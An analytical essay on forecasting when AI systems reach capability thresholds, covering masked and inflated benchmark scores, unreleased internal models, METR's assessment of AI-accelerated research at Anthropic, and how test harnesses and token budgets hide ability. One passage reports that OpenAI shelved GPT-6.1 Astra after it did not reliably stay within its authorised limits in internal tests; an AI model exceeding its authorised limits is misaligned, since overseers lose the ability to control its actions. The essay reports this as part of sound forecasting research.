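Slower training is harder to recognise than a complete stop. If underlying growth falls from three doublings a year to two, the measured series rises by two doublings a year, as it did with the growing mask. But the underlying crossing now comes after 24 months instead of 16. Someone who mistakes a growing mask for a real slowdown would expect eight more months to prepare than they have. Evidence about training itself, such as the number and size of training runs, can help prevent this mistake.

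### Inflating factors

Inflating factors enter the model as masks with the opposite sign. If *I* is the number of doublings they add to a score, measured capability is

*M*(*t*) = *U*(*t*) − *K*(*t*) + *I*(*t*).

Sarma and colleagues name two common sources of inflated scores: test items that leak into training data, and developers optimising for a benchmark instead of the ability behind it. Suppose there is no mask, but leaked items add one doubling to the current score. Underlying capability is six doublings below the threshold and, growing at three doublings a year, reaches it after 24 months. If inflation stays constant, the forecast is 20 months. If inflation grows by one doubling a year, the measured series rises by four doublings a year and the forecast is 15 months.

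That series has the same starting level and slope as the one with the shrinking mask, but its underlying crossing is eight months later. A mask disappears once tests bring out everything a system can do, whereas inflation can keep growing as developers train towards a benchmark, until they reach its maximum score. Masks and inflation may partly cancel when both are present, so a forecast that corrects for only one can be worse than one that corrects for neither.

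Fresh or private test items provide the second measurement here. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops 40% without the public tasks, which is 0.7 doublings, or about three months at three doublings a year. If the model had memorised those tasks, its horizon would be inflated by that much, though METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

Whether a gap counts as inflation also depends on the threshold. Naam compares time horizons predicted from ECI scores with success on the companies' own work, and finds the predictions 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, a little over five doublings in each case. This gap matters for a threshold defined by real research but not for one defined by METR's test tasks. Part of it may come from the human timings. Naam notes that a specialist might finish a task up to ten times faster than the skilled generalists whose times METR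 uses, which would account for up to 3.3 of the five doublings.

If the gap is also widening, as Naam claims, the trend is too steep. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. From March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. If the March and October curves must have the same slope, the doubling time is about 3.5 months, almost the same as the 3.6 months reported on METR's new suite. At 80% success, the first method gives a horizon that grows only from 13 minutes to 16, which supports Naam, but it extends the curves far below the shortest tasks in either band. Two bands are too few to show whether inflation is growing.

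### Where the model breaks down

The model represents ability as a single quantity with a single mask. Costa points out that ability may have several dimensions, and each can have its own mask. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. If a threshold requires two abilities, a system crosses it only when it has reached the required level in both. A forecaster who measures the mask on programming tasks and applies it to research judgement could get the wrong date even if the estimate for programming is perfect.

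Subtracting masks in doublings also assumes that a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which Lewis and Fithian both give reasons to doubt. A small improvement in testing could add several doublings to a horizon between 2 and 30 minutes, but it would add far fewer to one of several hours. A forecaster should therefore measure the mask on tasks about as long as those the newest models can do.

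The mask and underlying growth may also affect each other. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use. Some thought this could speed up a company's own research. If it did, *g* and *c* would rise together, and the measured slope could stay the same while underlying progress accelerated.

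Masks also differ between developers, and the public frontier is the highest measured score from any of them. Suppose company A's best system is at level 6 with a mask of 2 doublings, and company B's is at level 5 with a mask of half a doubling. The measured scores are 4 and 4.5, so B appears to lead. The true frontier is 6 and the measured frontier is 4.5, so the frontier's mask is 1.5 doublings, which matches neither company's. If A then releases its best system and testers bring out everything it can do, the measured frontier jumps by 1.5 doublings and A takes the lead.

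Such reversals are plausible because the leading companies are close together. Ho and colleagues estimated that they were probably a few months apart, or roughly one doubling at the example's pace. The frontier's slope can also change without any masking. A pseudonymous post in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment came out, argued that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025, which is visible in public scores. On this account, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and Anthropic's gain may have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later. Plotting each developer separately would at least distinguish a change of leader from a change in any one company's rate.

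## When the strongest models are not released

Even a separate plot for each developer shows only the models outsiders have been able to see, and most capability records date a model by its public release. Epoch AI, for example, lists GPT-4.5 under 27 February 2025, although the model's abilities existed before OpenAI released it. A late release puts the model's point too far to the right on the chart, and a model that is never released doesn't appear on it.

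Suppose a developer finishes training models in January, May and September, each with twice the time horizon of the one before. It releases the January model in March, keeps the May model for its own staff, and releases the September model the following January. By training date, the horizon doubles every four months. The release data omit the May model, and by release date the horizon quadruples in ten months, which is an average of one doubling every five months.

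Developers know both when their staff gain access to a model and when it is released. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of code written per employee that marks both dates for Claude Mythos Preview. Withholding models is not new. METR's investigation of Anthropic found an unreleased model from 2022, according to The Indian Express.

### The internal lead

The internal lead, *L*, is the time by which a developer's best unreleased model is ahead of the best public one. If *I*(*t*) is the capability of the best internal model on date *t*, the best public model is where the internal one was *L* earlier:

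*P*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − *L*(*t*)).

Suppose internal capability grows by *g* doublings a year from a starting level *I*₀, and the lead starts at *L*₀ and lengthens by *q* months every month. Substituting these into the first equation gives

*P*(*t*) = *I*₀ − *gL*₀ + *g*(1 − *q*)*t*.

If the lead is constant, *q* is zero, and the public series has the right slope but lags the internal one. If the lead grows by one month every four months, *q* is a quarter and the public slope is 75% of the internal slope, because public models advance by only three months of internal progress in every four calendar months. An internal doubling time of four months then appears in the public series as five months and ten days. This is the earlier masking model with the mask measured in time.

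The table assumes three doublings a year, as in the earlier worked example. The best internal model is four doublings below the threshold and has a four-month lead.

| Internal lead | Public slope as a share of internal slope | Internal crossing | Public crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at four months | 100% | 16 months | 20 months |
| Lengthens by one month every four | 75% | 16 months | 27 months |
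| Shortens by one month every four | 125% | 16 months | 16 months |

To calculate the internal crossing date from the public one, a forecaster has to subtract the lead as it will be on the public crossing date. In the second row, that lead is almost 11 months. Subtracting today's four-month lead instead puts the internal crossing after 23 months, which is nearly seven months too late.

The 75% figure also depends on measuring the lead against the calendar. If models finish training four months apart and the delay before release grows by one month with each model, releases come five months apart and the public slope is 80% of the internal one.

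Outsiders rarely know when training ended, but they sometimes learn how far ahead an internal model is. Dividing that gap by the pace of progress gives the lead in time. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described "Model 2", which it intended only for internal use. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. That is about five weeks of progress at the company's old pace of 15.5 points a year, or two and a half weeks at 1.9 times that pace. He suspects that the index understates the gap, because Anthropic probably gave Model 2 few general skills and because the jump was much bigger on a test of substituting for the company's researchers.

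Any such measurement also depends on when it is taken. The lead shrinks when a developer releases a model and grows until the next release, so it will be larger the week before a release than the week after.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, provides the fullest public evidence about one company's unreleased models. METR's staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Bot Mutiny puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much AI had contributed, and whether any bottleneck was likely to stop it. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

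According to thezvi, the evidence included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficiently Anthropic's methods used computing power and data. METR also interviewed about 15 staff, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's own scores for them, so any weakness in the company's testing carried over into the estimate.

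Three of the unreleased models were recent. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. 80,000 Hours, which published Rodriguez's account of the findings, describes all three as better than anything the public had seen.

METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did previously. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also used the interviews and internal records to reach its overall judgement of roughly twofold progress, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That judgement applies only to well-specified tasks.

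If progress becomes twice as fast, the increase equals the old pace. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of that increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. The same calculation gives 1.24 times at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 times at the high end, before allowing for error in the 80%.

The timing suggests that AI played a large role, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher also described finding promising directions because colleagues could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. But Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

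The staff polls add little. Users of the best internal model reported a twelvefold gain, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because respondents gave them little thought and a gain for one person doesn't mean an equal gain for the whole company.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up would give away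 commercial secrets and help other developers go faster.

Readers cannot recalculate the 80% because METR published no figures for the separate stages of training. They also cannot judge for themselves whether a bottleneck is near, see what METR learned about future models, or learn how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this division, but Anthropic withdrew that part of the project midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

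Outsiders can argue about the index. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he thinks the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. (METR's figure for models from all developers is also 1.4, but for a different reason.) Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced that it was right.

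Shlegeris's reply explains why METR might be right even if Ord's reading of the index is correct, but the conclusion then depends on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Forecasters who trust METR's judgement can use twofold progress as the central case, while those relying only on published evidence should give considerable weight to figures near 1.4.

### Estimates with and without the unreleased models

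System cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models, give lower figures. In September, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The table lists that figure with the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 and METR's figure.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
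| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

If the public slope is 1.7 and the internal slope is 1.9, the public slope is 89% of the internal one. By the lead formula, the lead would then have lengthened by about one month in every ten, or five to six weeks over the year since October 2025. The uncertainty is much larger than this estimate. With the public slope held at 1.7, the lead would have shortened by a month and a half at the lower end of METR's interval and lengthened by almost five months at the upper end.

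A constant lead could produce the same difference if the series dates the older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of their training. A line from a public model to an unreleased one a year later then covers 12 months of progress plus the lead. A six-week lead is enough to turn 1.7 into 1.9. A three-month lead would make a steady trend look 25% faster, because the line would fit 15 months of progress into 12.

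If the lead is lengthening, forecasts from public models will be later than the dates when internal models cross the threshold, by a growing amount. If the faster internal slope is only an artefact of mixed dates, the public slope is correct. Telling the two explanations apart requires training dates for the older models as well. METR's data includes an unreleased 2022 model, which suggests that the early part of the series is not purely public, but one model is little evidence of how Anthropic dated the rest.

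### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 matters more than usual because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, the point at which AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. The policy treats this as an early warning. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development.

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February report in the spring and found that the evidence on automated research did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR thought the survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample and questions that were not detailed enough. It also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

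In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning they no longer registered improvements. The private version of the report, which METR also read, was more equivocal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

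Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

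Anthropic's September figure of at least 1.5 means the true value could have been below or above two. That month Amodei also called for developers to slow the pace of improvement, and Brinsa notes that his first concern was AI's growing role in building its successors. After METR's assessment appeared in November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

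Accounts of what Anthropic has said since then conflict. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic, in the latest filing for its stock market listing, accepted that it had crossed the threshold, given its current pace and what it expected from its next models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic may cross it soon and has not said that any current model has done so. Both accounts involve future models, so they may differ over whether an expected crossing counts. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

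Part of the dispute may come from different readings of the factor of two. METR's central judgement puts Anthropic at the threshold if the factor means total progress compared with the past, but METR's central figures give only 1.8 if it means research speed compared with having no AI. For AI's contribution alone to double the old pace, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast, which is well within METR's range. But researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so comparing with no AI would give a higher figure than comparing with those years.

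The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so neither reading can show whether Anthropic was at 1.97 or 2.03. Someone forecasting this threshold has to decide whether Anthropic's declaration, METR's judgement or a particular index will resolve the question, because in November 2026 these could have led to three different answers.

### Restricted, shelved and paused models

Several developers held back models or training in 2026, with different effects on a trend.

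| What the developer did | Cases in 2026 | Underlying capability | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Claude Mythos models, full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra | Unaffected | Too low unless outside testers have access and publish |
| Kept or shelved a finished model | Anthropic's Model 2, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Unaffected | No point for the model |
| Paused training | OpenAI in August and September | Grows more slowly | Accurate, if releases keep pace |

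Forecasters can sometimes track a model that most people cannot use. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, but outsiders could still place it on capability charts using published scores. Anthropic has continued to restrict the Mythos line. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic released one new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Tests of Fable 5.2 may therefore measure the shared model's general ability well but its ability in those two fields poorly.

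OpenAI applied a similar restriction within a single model. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would allow only a small group of testers to use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. A tester with ordinary access would underestimate the model's time horizon on hacking tasks but could measure its mathematical ability accurately, so a single lead for the whole model would be wrong for both.

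A shelved model is harder to allow for. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If OpenAI releases it later, the chart will date its abilities later than OpenAI had them. If not, the public will see those abilities only in a successor. While a developer keeps training but releases nothing better, its internal models' lead over its public ones grows by a month every month, and the public trend is flat.

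OpenAI also paused training, which does not itself hide capabilities. It stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models. If a developer pauses training but keeps releasing finished models, public progress temporarily runs faster than internal progress, and the gap between its internal and public models shrinks. If it also stops releases, neither internal nor public capability advances, and the gap stays the same.

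OpenAI took both steps in September, so a forecaster could not tell from a flat stretch in its public scores that autumn which one had caused it. Companies can reverse such decisions within days. A forecaster who adjusts for them should record the date of the last announcement used and not assume that a pause is still in force, or a release still shelved, months later.

### Allowing for the lead in a forecast

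METR's investigation provides a rough check on the 1.2-month median lead that AI 2027's forecasters subtracted. Anthropic finished Model 2 in July, and according to 80,000 Hours, the public had still seen nothing better in early November. So Anthropic's lead was at least three months, more than twice AI 2027's median but within its 80% interval, which extended to six months.

The release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report may have reduced that lead. If their underlying model was Model 4, it was released no more than ten weeks after training ended. If it was weaker than Model 4, part of the lead remained. An estimate of three months made on 5 November may therefore have been out of date by the following week, and it never applied to OpenAI or Google.

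A forecast should first state which model it covers: the best internal model at any developer, the best model a vetted company can use, or the best model anyone can buy. These could reach the same threshold months apart. Someone preparing for an AI company to automate its own research needs the internal date, while a hospital planning to buy an AI system needs the public one. A forecast of the internal date can't rely on Anthropic's lead alone, because another company may be further ahead in private.

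The forecaster should then plot each model by the date its training ended and keep the release date in a second column. Where the training date is unknown, the forecaster can estimate it by moving the release date back by a range of possible gaps between training and release. If only some training dates are available, fitting the public and internal series separately is safer than adding internal points to the end of a public trend line.

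In the earlier example, which used METR's 2023 window and the January 2026 data, released models would reach a one-month horizon on 5 September 2027. The next table shows when internal models would reach it. In the last two rows, the internal models' lead starts at 1.2 months in November 2025, as in AI 2027, and grows over the 21 months until released models reach the horizon.

| Internal lead | Lead at the public crossing | Internal crossing |
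|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1.2 months | 1.2 months | late July 2027 |
| Constant at four months | 4 months | early May 2027 |
| Lengthens by one month every ten | 3.3 months | late May 2027 |
| Lengthens by one month every four | 6.5 months | mid-February 2027 |

The first three rows move the date by one to four months, far less than the 18 months between the dates given by METR's shortest and longest windows. The correction has an effect comparable to the choice of window only if the lead lengthens quickly, and METR's figures are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic's lead has done so. Even slow lengthening matters for a threshold several years away, since a lead that grows by one month every ten months will be six months longer after five years.

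The correction also depends on which data the forecast uses. If the trend is based on internal scores dated by the end of training, it already estimates when a model will reach the threshold internally, and subtracting a lead would count the same months twice. To predict a public release from such a trend, the forecaster has to add the lead.

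## When tests do not bring out what a model can do

A model that outsiders can use may still score below its ability, because a test measures the model together with the testers' setup. The testers decide how much text the model may produce, which tools it gets, what it can remember and how many attempts it has. Researchers call this work elicitation, which also includes any further training the testers give the model. Weak elicitation is a masking factor, and it distorts the slope of a trend if it hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's.

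The idea goes back to Davidson and colleagues (2023), who found, according to a summary by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, that some improvements made after training raised performance as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would. Models and the software around them have changed a lot since then. Newer experiments measure the effect directly by keeping the model the same and changing one part of the test.

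### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players, not just on the share of games it solves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two sets of scores for the same model on the same games, one from each of two harnesses. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects a model to its task. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing earlier messages with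 a summary, a process called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap | Adapter cost as a share of Standard cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points | 66% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 points | 49% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 points | 46% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 points | 40% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 81 points | 56% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 62 points | 47% |

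The headline figures, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the adapter, are the best scores on each and come from different effort settings. The adapter was cheaper at every setting, so extra spending does not explain its advantage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort.

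OpenAI had described the cause in July, based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so on each turn the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

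The main argument for using the Standard score to track a trend is that it treats all models alike. Older models already have scores on the Standard harness, and no developer can raise its own result by supplying better software. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general system should be able to solve the games through this minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down.

OpenAI argues for testing its models with the settings it uses in its own products. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. Product settings also suit threshold forecasts, which concern the first *system* with an ability, because a model running in its maker's software is a system.

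The Standard scores are better for estimating a slope because they form a series. The adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do now, but it is so close to the maximum that it cannot show further progress. The Standard slope may also be too shallow. The memory features added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's at maximum effort. This suggests that Standard testing hides more capability over time, although Sol's figures come from the public games and Astra's from a semi-private set. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them clearly.

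Combining scores from the two harnesses in one trend is an error. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the other. Changing the harness accounts for 37 points of that 92-point rise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. A forecast that ARC-AGI-3 scores would pass 95% in 2026 has come true on the harness used for Astra's score but, as of September, not on the Standard harness.

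### Token and time budgets

Testers usually stop an attempt after a set number of tokens, actions or hours. If a model was still making progress when it reached the limit, its failure is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments that the institute and the security company Irregular ran on older and newer models in early 2026. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular up to 1,000 actions. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Older models gained less from larger budgets. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the expense comes mostly from running many tasks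 several times.

How much models gain from a larger budget depends on the kind of test. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much six models improved when their budget rose from a typical published level to a much higher one.

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
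| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two programming tests show little gain partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench needs another explanation, because a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference there. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model answering a medical question cannot do this. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

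METR (2026) found no large effect of token budget on time horizons in software. Raising the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens in one set-up barely changed a preliminary measurement. A model that often hits its limit may not need a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached a 2.5-million-token limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but its success rate hardly rose with the budget, so it was probably using tokens without making progress. A success rate that is still rising at the limit is better evidence that a higher limit would help.

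Comparisons with humans can also hide what a model can do. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, notes that in OpenAI's PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning research, human researchers scored about twice as high as the best AI agent but had four times as long. The difference in time mattered less in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours on the task.

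Falling prices make large token budgets easier to afford, which should reduce how much capability tests miss because of small budgets. But frontier tasks are also getting longer, and longer tasks need more tokens. If testers leave their budgets unchanged, the growing need for tokens can outweigh the fall in prices.

### How a fixed budget bends a trend

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compared the time a skilled person would need for each of 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the time, though with wide variation. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first. This hides more of what newer models can do, because older models would have failed those tasks anyway.

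AISI calculated 80% time horizons on its hacking tasks at two token budgets. The frontier horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, a difference of 2.8 doublings. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The effect on a forecast can be large. The next table uses a threshold of 167 hours at 80% success on such tasks. For illustration, it also uses the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI had estimated earlier at the small budget. Dividing that doubling time by 1.6 gives 2.9 months at the large budget.

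| Starting horizon and slope | Time to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Small-budget horizon, small-budget slope | 30 months |
| Large-budget horizon, small-budget slope | 17 months |
| Large-budget horizon, large-budget slope | 11 months |

These are not real forecasts. The 4.7-month figure covers models since late 2024, while the 60% figure covers a shorter period. AISI had also said in May that its longest hacking task takes a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably comes from extending the fitted curve past that task. Still, in the table, correcting only the starting horizon removes about two thirds of the error.

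Even the larger budget will become too small as tasks get longer. If the tokens needed rise in proportion to task length, a 167-hour task needs about 12 times the budget that just suffices for a 14-hour one. A budget that grows with the task avoids this problem. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that costs can rise because models take on larger tasks or because they use more computation relative to what a person would cost for the same task. If testers set the budget at a fixed share of the human cost, it grows with the size of the task, while spending relative to the human cost stays constant.

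The amount of capability hidden by a limited token budget need not keep growing. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six tests, newer models used fewer tokens to solve the tasks within their reach, which lets them do more with the same budget. Most of the improvement, however, came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined. A budget above that number for the newest model hides little of what it can do, but testers have to find the number again for each generation.

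### The software around the model

A harness determines which tools a model can use, what it sees after each action and what it can recall later. The harness's effect can be as large as several months of progress or too small to detect.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined a public leaderboard for SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems. For a model that appeared with two or more scaffolds, the gap between its best and worst scores was typically 15.6 percentage points. When developers resubmitted the same model and scaffold later, the gap was typically 5.4 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems. Because different teams submitted these results, the scaffolds may also have differed in budget and number of attempts.

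The effect of the scaffold may be shrinking for this kind of work. In the figures collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on different scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The range is also narrower in log-odds, so scores nearing 100% do not fully explain the narrowing. One scaffold used with Opus 4.5 had about 100 lines of code and scored within a point of a much larger system. But the figures for the newer models cover only three scaffolds.

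The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the practical progress in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, and that METR's chart missed this progress because it used other software. In February 2026, METR compared these products with its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, and also found little difference. ReAct, the simpler of the two, lets a model act, see the result and act again. Triframe proposes several actions at each step and has the model rate them.

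METR kept the model fixed, checked large failures for technical faults and recalculated the time horizons on resampled tasks. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. This is good evidence that METR's time horizons for those two models were not too low because it had tested them without commercial software such as Claude Code and Codex. It does not settle the post's claim about practical work, because people usually guide these products during a task, whereas the models METR tested worked alone.

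Scaffolds can matter a great deal for some combinations of model and task. Gundlach and colleagues used a leaderboard that runs 18 models on several scaffolds and records the cost. In some cases, a scaffold designed for the benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. On another benchmark, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 similarly did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Testing every model on the same harness can therefore favour some models over others.

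A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five coding agents that all used GPT-4o. The best agent solved 147 of 300 problems, and the five together solved 184. The 37-problem difference overstates the effect of the scaffolds, because five attempts with a single scaffold would also have solved some extra problems by chance. Chance variation is also a reason to give small leaderboard gaps little weight. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that only the largest difference between any two harnesses was distinguishable from zero.

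These results are compatible with the huge gap on ARC-AGI-3. METR's harnesses already gave models what its tasks required, while ARC Prize's Standard harness removed reasoning that Astra would have used over hundreds of moves. The harness mask will probably shrink where simple software is enough, but grow where developers train new models to depend on features that a common harness lacks.

### Attempts and feedback

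Many tests accept only one answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly within an attempt and counted the task as solved if any answer was right. This raised scores above those for the first answer alone, by amounts ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it.

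They also calculated what would happen if ten separate attempts shared the token budget of one long attempt. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only three to six points on the other three tests. Newer models gained less from the extra attempts on all five tests, and several did worse on FrontierMath than with a single long attempt. Testing with one long attempt therefore seems to hide less of what newer models can do.

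Whether the extra successes from repeated attempts count as ability depends on whether the threshold involves a task where the user can identify the right answer. A programmer can find the one working answer among ten by running a test, but a patient given ten diagnoses has no such check. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests. METR's time horizon avoids this problem because it is based on the average success rate over several attempts.

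Strict limits on attempts and tools might also explain part of why measures of recent progress disagree. WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, allows five code submissions and no outside tools. If newer models improved mainly at long tasks that use tools, this set-up would hide the improvement. Epoch AI offers the limits only as a possible explanation, and checking it would require running old and new models under looser rules.

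### Missing further training

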